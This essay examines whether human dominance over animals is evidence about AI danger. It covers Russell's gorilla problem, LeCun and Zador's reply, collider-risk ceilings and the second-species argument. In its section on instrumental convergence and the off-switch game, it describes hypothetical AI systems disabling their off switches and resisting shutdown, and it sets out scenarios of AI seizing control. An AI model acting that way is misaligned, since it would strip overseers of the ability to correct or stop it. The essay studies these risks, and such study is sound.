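# Human and Animal Intelligence as Existence Proofs about AI Danger

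## What an existence proof is, and the two lessons drawn from human intelligence

Humans are the only clear example of human-level general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) therefore often cite humans, some as proof that general intelligence is dangerous and others as proof that it can be safe. Those who see danger observe that humans now decide whether other primates survive, and they expect a machine much more intelligent than people to have the same power over people. Others observe that billions of people live together under laws and customs, mostly in peace, and that intelligence does not by itself make anyone want to rule.

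Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of the dominance reading, the view that human power over other species shows what a smarter agent does to weaker ones. In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he wrote that chimpanzees and other animals survive only because humans allow it, and that humans have already wiped out other species. In a passage that appears in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he calls the question of whether people can keep their supremacy among much more intelligent machines "the gorilla problem". He was still using the comparison in September 2026, when he told an interviewer for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that chimpanzees cannot understand how humans might make them extinct, because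 they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons.

The cooperative reading is that human social life shows general intelligence can be constrained and mostly peaceful. Deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a version of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them, and that humans associate it with dominance because they evolved as often violent primates, among whom cleverness helped win status and offspring. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason they would want to take over.

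### What a single case can prove

An existence proof is one real case showing that something is possible. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) used humans in this way to settle whether a machine could think like a human. He wrote that such machines already exist and that he was one of them. A human brain is a physical system that thinks, so no law of physics forbids a thinking physical system. One brain is enough to establish this, but human brains don't show whether a thinking machine can be made from silicon or how long it would take to build.

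The same logic applies to danger. A single harmless general intelligence refutes the claim that every general intelligence is dangerous, and a single harmful one refutes the claim that none is. The two can both exist, in which case some general intelligences are dangerous and some are not. That would be true whether one in a billion were dangerous or all but one were.

Applying this to humans brings two complications. First, danger is relative to whoever might be harmed. The same person can be harmless to a neighbour and a mortal threat to a gorilla, so the observations behind the two readings do not conflict. Peace among humans is between agents of roughly equal ability, while humans dominate animals that are far less capable. Second, a human is not an AI. A peaceful human refutes the claim that every general intelligence is dangerous, but not the narrower claim that every *artificial* one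 is. Likewise, a violent human does not refute the claim that no artificial one is dangerous.

Few people in the dispute defend a universal claim. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell called it "feasible but not easy" to solve the safety problem well enough for AI to move forward. At the more pessimistic end, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduction to extinction risk, that a superintelligent AI is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals. Examples of kind humans, however many, don't refute that claim, because it allows for exceptions.

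LeCun and Zador make one proper use of an existence proof. They cite female Asian elephants, which live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone and whose females do not seek dominance. If those descriptions are right, intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate. But in their Scientific American essay they also claim that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. This is a prediction about a whole class of machines, which the animal examples cannot establish, so it depends on their argument about natural selection.

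The absence of cases proves even less than a single case does. It counts as evidence only to the extent that the event has had chances to occur, and superintelligent machines have so far had none. Russell lists arguments he has heard from AI researchers and thinks barely worth answering, including that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over, and that machines have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, never will. His 2016 essay has a good counterexample to this reasoning. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine"; by Russell's account, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day.

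### The terms of the dispute

*General intelligence* is the ability to do many kinds of things, as opposed to skill at one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, can only play Go, whereas a person can learn Go and also settle a quarrel between children. Bensinger and colleagues describe AI companies as aiming for systems that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation.

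*Superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task, including physics research and diplomatic negotiation. Michael I. Jordan, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told the interviewer Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that he would not call the concept absurd, but that it is a science-fiction term which does harm once it dominates public debate. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, and that this has not improved their position relative to ours. One side can therefore hold decisive power without being ahead on every dimension. The reply seems right, though it leaves open which dimensions matter.

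*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want it to pursue. The stock example of a mismatch is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses him to illustrate the gap between a stated wish and a real one. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a modern example. Social media companies design their algorithms to maximise clicks. An algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell argues that the algorithms learn to change people.

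The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. Some researchers doubt that the thesis is true at the highest levels of intelligence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as not killing everyone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that it would understand but denies that this helps, because the machine has no reason to treat the trouble as a problem unless its goals include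 avoiding it.

LeCun and Zador, who are optimistic about AI, assert nearly the same thesis when they write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They find this reassuring because they assume people will set the goals and set them well, whereas Russell is alarmed because he thinks people cannot write their goals down completely. Like an existence proof, the thesis is only a claim about possibility. It means that intelligence does not automatically bring good goals, but it can't be used to predict which goals a particular way of building AI will produce.

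*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find resources, power and survival useful. In Russell's example from Scientific American, a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even though nobody gave it a fear of death, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Besides survival and resources, Swoboda and colleagues list improving one's own thinking and preventing others from changing one's goals as aims that would serve almost any goal.

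The two readings conflict over self-preservation. LeCun has often said that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that AIs will pursue it anyway, as a means to whatever goals people do build in. If Russell is right, the absence of natural selection is much less reassuring than LeCun and Zador think.

The strength of the incentive depends on the design, however, as Russell himself insists. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a model called the off-switch game, in which the robot is unsure what its human wants. Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the human switches it off exactly when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,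 so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the human might press the switch by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch. Russell's alarm is therefore about machines that pursue a fixed objective. He regards this as the standard way of designing AI and wants to replace it.

### Could it, would it, and how likely is it?

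People who use the human case tend to conflate three questions: whether a smarter agent could overpower others, whether it would want to, and how likely that outcome is. Russell separates ability from motive when he is being careful. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that the problem comes from "a combination of misalignment and competence" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). Both are necessary, because a competent system is useful if it has the right goals, and a system with the wrong goals is only a nuisance if it is incompetent.

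Sceptics divide along the same line. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of reasons for not worrying, separates "how-skeptics", who think that a superintelligence could not take over, from "why-skeptics", who think that it would not want to. It cites a UK poll of people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Of these, 34% said that AI would not be able to defeat humanity and 35% said that it would not want to. (Respondents could evidently give several reasons, since 61% said that civilisation would be destroyed before AI got the chance.)

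The human record offers a real but vague precedent on ability. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the essayist Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which capacities would make people helpless. Anyone who uses the comparison has to say what the machine can do and how this becomes power over people who may resist. The objection is fair, because humans and gorillas show that a difference in intelligence *can* end in total control, but not which part of the difference caused it. Russell tries to fill the gap in his NDTV interview. He suggests that AI systems could talk people into a nuclear war, or could act through the laboratories, factories and robots that people hand over to them, but these are separate claims that no fact about apes supports.

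LeCun's argument about AI's ability differs from his argument about its motives. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI develops too gradually for a system with superhuman powers to appear suddenly and take over (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Only the point about gradual development bears on superintelligence, and it is independent of the argument about natural selection.

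"Want" here should cover any goal whose pursuit would harm others, including goals that have nothing to do with them. The coffee robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Checking motives only for hatred or ambition would miss the case that worries Russell most.

If a catastrophe requires both ability and motive, its probability is the probability that AI could overpower humanity, multiplied by the probability that it would try, given that it could. Someone who puts the first at 90% and the second at 10% arrives at 9%, and so does someone who swaps the two figures, so two people can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing about both factors. To find the beliefs behind people's conclusions about existential risk, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises. This gave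 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, which the study compared in pairs, one from each side. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements in a pair concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% values. One of the optimists' recurring arguments was that AI lacks the drives that would motivate it to do harm, because it is designed and not evolved. The guests of one podcast are not a sample of expert opinion, and the method captures only the reasons that people give in public. Still, the pattern suggests that the two camps mostly share their values and their picture of the present, and disagree about what a superintelligence could and would do.

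Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. LeCun has "zero concerns" about it (Forlini, 2026). Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who has called a 10% chance within 20 years reasonable but has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Russell told Mint and others in New Delhi that some AI companies publicly put the risk at 10–20%, and that engineers inside them had privately told him 60 or 70%. None of these figures can be based on past cases, because there have been no superintelligences. Physicists judging whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth were better placed, since they could use the cosmic-ray argument that nature has already produced vast numbers of equally violent collisions without disaster.

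## What it takes to put an empirical ceiling on a catastrophe: the collider case

An empirical ceiling is an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, derived from observed outcomes rather than theory. Physicists calculated several between 1999 and 2008, when some people feared that two new machines might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, collides gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei. Theory suggested that both were safe, but it was incomplete, so the physicists also looked at what similar collisions had done in nature.

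### The feared events

The alarm over RHIC may have started with the physicist Frank Wilczek, who in July 1999 compared a hypothetical particle, the strangelet, to ice-nine, a fictional substance that would freeze an ocean on contact. Brookhaven's director asked a committee that included Wilczek to review the possible disasters. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) discusses three of them.

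One feared outcome was a black hole that would swallow the matter around it. The committee dismissed this quickly, because even on generous assumptions gravity in a RHIC collision is too weak to form one by a factor of about 10²². Another was vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough collision could push a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

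The committee spent most of its effort on strangelets. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks, while a strangelet would also contain many strange quarks and might be more stable. If it had a negative charge, it would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, and then do the same to the next. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, follow this process until the whole Earth has become a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and remain in matter like any other nucleus.

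The disaster can therefore happen only if strange matter is stable, small lumps of it last long enough, the collider can make one, and that lump has a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely and considered the theoretical case against the disaster sufficient. Dar and colleagues thought the available theoretical tools could not settle the question, and tried to do without them.

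### Counting the collisions that have already happened

Cosmic rays are particles that cross space at close to the speed of light, and some hit with far more energy than any collider can supply. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the dispute, RHIC's defenders argued that if such collisions could set off a disaster, cosmic rays would have destroyed the Moon and many other bodies long ago. The relevant measure is how much energy is packed into a very small volume. Jaffe and colleagues point out that, judged by total energy alone, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any collider experiment.

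In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match one of these collisions. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its age (4.5 billion years) gives more than 3 × 10²² impacts, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so its total is equivalent to about a billion programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the equivalent is about 10³¹ programmes.

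RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Jaffe and colleagues compared this with collisions on the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS. For vacuum decay, they could count collisions everywhere in space from which a disaster would have had time to reach us, about 10⁴⁷ in total. Dividing 2 × 10¹¹ by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

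### From zero disasters to a maximum probability

The general formula is simple. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of disaster, and the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all pass without disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

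When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *p* were larger than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

| Trials without a disaster | Exact limit on *p* | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 0.0003% |

Ten trials without a catastrophe rule out very little. An activity that kills everyone one time in four would still get through ten trials about 6% of the time. A million trials without a catastrophe lower the upper limit on the risk to three in a million per trial.

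The RHIC committee divided by *n* without the factor of 3, which gives only about 63% confidence, but at 10⁻³⁶ this makes no practical difference. For the LHC, one can treat a whole experimental programme as a single trial. The Earth's 100,000 programmes then give a limit of 3 in 100,000, the Sun's billion a limit of 3 in a billion, and the 10³¹ for all stars a limit of 3 × 10⁻³¹. The Earth's own survival is fairly weak evidence, even taken at face value.

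A ceiling is also different from an estimate. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), stresses that a record without disasters is consistent with a true risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory predicts for the strangelet disaster. He contrasts this with a story about Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. By the formula, a limit of three in a million would require a million harmless explosions. No atomic bomb had yet been exploded, and Kent found no basis for the number in the project's technical analysis.

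### Four conditions, and how the physicists met them

The cosmic-ray argument works only if four conditions hold. The natural events must involve the same mechanism as the feared one. They must be at least as extreme. There must be many of them, independent of one another. We must also have been able to observe a bad outcome if one had occurred. An argument for a similar ceiling on the risk from artificial minds has to meet the same conditions.

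It was easy to show that natural proton collisions are extreme enough, since the most energetic cosmic rays carry about 1,000 times the energy that matches the LHC. Gold was harder. Very heavy nuclei are rare among cosmic rays, and Jaffe and colleagues knew of no direct measurements of them at RHIC's energies, so they had to extrapolate. Their limits from the Moon's survival show how much depends on the closeness of the match:

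| Collisions counted on the Moon | Limit on the probability that RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit at all) |

The committee took the strictest limit most seriously because it believed that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough to stand in for gold. Both beliefs are reasonable, but they come from theory, so the ceiling rested partly on judgment about which differences between the natural and artificial collisions mattered, not on observation alone.

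The most serious objection was that colliders and cosmic rays produce particles at different speeds, so the mechanism might not be the same. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle can come out almost at rest, but when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it makes keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up in the lunar soil before it could stop and start absorbing nuclei, whereas a slow one from RHIC might survive. The Moon's survival might therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

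Dar and colleagues answered by considering a natural equivalent of a collider, the head-on collision of two cosmic rays in space. Such collisions are rare, but galaxies are so large and old that many have occurred. A slow strangelet made this way would drift in the gas between the stars until some of the gas formed a new star, which the strangelet would then consume in something like a supernova. Let *p* be the probability that one collision makes a slow strangelet. By their calculation, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and is about 10¹⁰ years old, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This puts *p* below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC produces 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions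 a year, so its risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

This answer also has a gap. A strangelet might last the ten-millionth of a second or so it takes to stop and grow in the material around RHIC, but decay long before a star could form around it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such loopholes in the limits, some of them new, though none affected the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues considered the assumptions behind these loopholes contrived, but conceded that anyone who insists on the worst case is left with "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

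Later experiments closed part of the gap. By 2008 RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, and a single model described the particles from both copper and gold collisions. According to Ellis and colleagues, this supports using iron in place of gold. In the model, collisions reach more than a trillion degrees, a temperature at which a strangelet is extremely unlikely to form.

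Physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but no experiment has observed this directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if one did not evaporate. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even at the high speed of one made by a cosmic ray, so the Earth's survival is evidence that charged ones are harmless. It is weaker evidence about neutral ones, because a fast one could pass straight through the Earth, whereas a slow one from the LHC might stay.

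Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. How quickly the hole grows depends on the distance below which extra dimensions of space, if they exist, change the strength of gravity. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the solar system ends. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Every possible distance falls in at least one of these ranges, so no value leaves the Earth in danger. They also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. This is the most convincing of the collider arguments because it reaches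 a limit even under worst-case assumptions.

Independence was less of a problem, since one cosmic ray does not influence the next. But the fates of the bodies they strike would not be independent if the destruction of one planet released particles that destroyed its neighbours. The survival of all the planets would then be only slightly stronger evidence than the survival of one.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

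The Earth's survival can't by itself show that cosmic rays are harmless, because nobody would be here to notice if they had destroyed it. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if vacuum decay sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, the few surviving observers would still look back on a long, quiet history.

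The effect undermines the most impressive figure from RHIC, the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for vacuum decay. That calculation took our existence as proof that none of the 10⁴⁷ collisions had triggered a disaster, but if one had, we would not be here to observe it.

We can avoid this problem by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Astronomers could detect a planet that had collapsed into a black hole or strange matter by its pull on the other planets, so they know that this has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom add planets seen passing in front of other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old. The white dwarfs and neutron stars that Giddings and Mangano used are equally good evidence. The Moon is weaker evidence, because its violent conversion into strange matter might also have ended life on Earth.

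None of this helps with vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and so give no warning. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date the Earth formed. Suppose disasters sterilise regions of space at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region survives for a time *t* is then e^(−*t*/τ). If τ is short, few regions survive for long, and most observers live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the estimated number of habitable planets that formed at each date by this survival chance to get the range of formation dates that observers should expect to find.

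The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters destroyed a given planet once every 1.1 billion years on average, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed that late or later. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Using the RHIC report's claim that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, they put the collider risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

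Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the reasoning contains a basic error. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so every planet has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years, whenever it formed, and the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the danger. He is right about asteroids and strangelets. His objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming later in the region it destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom need the formation date most for this case. Kent also disputes the factor of 1,000, because on conservative assumptions the RHIC report supports only a factor of 10.

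### How low the ceiling has to be

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent argues that even a limit of one in a trillion is not obviously small enough when the whole world is at stake. He multiplies the published limits by the number of people who would die. Dar and colleagues' limit for ten years of RHIC was 2 × 10⁻⁸, which allows an expected 120 deaths in a world of six billion people. The weakest of the usable lunar limits, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000.

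Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three who calculated the first limit, called this multiplication "absurd". The true expected number of deaths may well be zero, but someone who relies only on the ceiling has no grounds for assuming that the true risk is lower. Kent asks whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the limit, and he doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. This seems right, and it shows that the physicists also needed their theoretical arguments.

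Both safety studies also described their limits carelessly. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the risk over that time adds up to about 1, so the limit is consistent with RHIC probably destroying the Earth within that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report called a limit of one in 5,000 a "comfortable margin of error". The revised report dropped such remarks after Kent criticised them.

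Kent takes his own standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which in effect forbid a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Also counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live in the next billion years lowers it to 10⁻²², though Kent admits this step is controversial. He partly accepts the objection that he ignores the benefits of the research, but replies that benefits could make a risk worth taking without making it negligible, and the public had heard only that it was negligible.

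The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues more generally that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, he concludes that those who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk have the heavier burden of proof. Experience alone rarely meets that burden. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. By the 3/*n* formula, the managers would have needed 300,000 launches without a loss to establish their figure, or one a day for more than 800 years.

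One objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give there are far from tiny. His principle sets only how low a risk has to be before we can ignore it, so whether a particular risk is that low is a separate question.

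### When the argument itself may be wrong

On paper, the LHC's 3 × 10⁻³¹ satisfies even Kent's strictest standard. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. The overall probability also has to include the chance that the argument is flawed. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument:

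P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Replacing one in a billion with 3 × 10⁻³¹ would hardly change the total.

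A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The collider literature contains errors too, including the selection effect in the vacuum-decay calculation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the case against dangerous black holes kept changing: assurances from 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken, a 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation, and the 2008 work added several further arguments. It also notes that these changes do not make the LHC dangerous.

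The other number in the example, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to defend for colliders. As Jaffe and colleagues pointed out about their own limits, a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make strangelets more likely to exist. The theoretical reasons for doubting that strangelets exist would still stand, so the true figure could be far below one in 1,000. But that estimate would come from theory, and an empirical ceiling was attractive because it seemed to make theory unnecessary.

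Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider arguments are less independent than this. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote both the LHC safety review and the black-hole study it relied on. Kent adds that the limits from the Moon and the stars depend on some of the same physics as the theoretical case, so one mistake could weaken both.

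## The argument from human dominance over other species

The physicists who put limits on collider risk could draw on vast numbers of natural collisions. People who argue from human dominance have a single species to draw on. Their argument has five steps:

1. Humans decide the fate of other species.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. AI could surpass humans in the same respect.
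4. The aims of such an AI could conflict with ours, or ignore us.
5. So AI could come to decide our fate, and we might not survive.

Steps 1 to 3 are only about power. Parents have almost complete power over a newborn baby, and most use it well, so the argument also needs the step about aims. Anyone who claims that AI "probably will" decide our fate, not just that it could, has to show that each step is likely to hold for AI in particular.

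### Versions of the argument

The worry is much older than Russell's gorilla problem. Russell quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who wrote that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing thought that even if we kept such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. The Economist's reviewer of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also thought that introducing "a second intelligent species onto Earth" deserved hard thinking.

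Russell uses the apes only to show what it is like to be the weaker party. His case that a machine would have harmful aims rests on his separate criticism of fixed objectives.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a fuller version, which he calls the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. If AIs become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and do not want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo breaks the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will be misaligned with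 ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He argues only that there is a "significant chance" of this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is more reserved. Carlsmith grants that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should be careful about building humans, and that we should be careful for the same reason. But he calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He questions how much control humans have, whether intelligence explains it, and whether we are in the chimpanzees' position. In a later essay, he describes the second species argument as the most succinct case for AI risk, but again says its logic is not airtight.

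Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state a far stronger conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument from human dominance needs substantial further support to reach that conclusion, because humans have wiped out some species but not others, such as gorillas.

### How much control humans really have

Human control over other species is patchy. People have been killing rats in cities for centuries without eliminating them, and ants live in kitchens where people don't want them. Bacteria and viruses have no brains, yet they kill millions of people every year. In 1932 the Australian army used machine guns against emus that were eating farmers' wheat in Western Australia, but withdrew with most of the birds still alive.

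These cases suggest that control depends heavily on the weaker species' traits. Rats, ants and microbes are small, numerous and quick to breed, so killing many of them has little effect on the population. Gorillas are large, few and slow to breed. Humans also breed slowly, but there are about eight billion of us spread around the world, which makes us harder to get rid of than gorillas. But unlike rats, most people depend on farms, power grids and supply chains that an intelligent opponent could attack. Australia could presumably have killed more emus by spending more, so its failure shows that controlling even a species of bird can take a lot of effort.

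Rats have survived human hostility, but they have no say in what humans do. If people ended up in the same position towards AI, they would still have lost control of their future. The hard cases refute the claim that a smarter species controls every other species, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a smarter species can hold decisive power over some others, which these cases do not refute.

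Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice is more awkward for the argument. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes the same point about elephants and gnats (x-risk is short for existential risk). Elephants do not rule gnats, and do not obviously have more control over the environment than gnats. A large advantage in intelligence has therefore existed many times without producing dominance. Either intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, or something else made humans powerful.

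### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of what sets human minds apart. One is that our larger brains make us better at every kind of thinking. If so, young children should beat apes by about the same margin on all kinds of task. The other is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and gain their other abilities by using these skills to absorb what their group knows. In that case, preschool children should be well ahead of apes on social tasks but roughly level with them on tasks about the physical world.

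The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. None of them had seen the tests before. Each did 16 tasks over several days, taking three to five hours in total. The physical tasks, such as keeping track of a reward as the experimenter moved it, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

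| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
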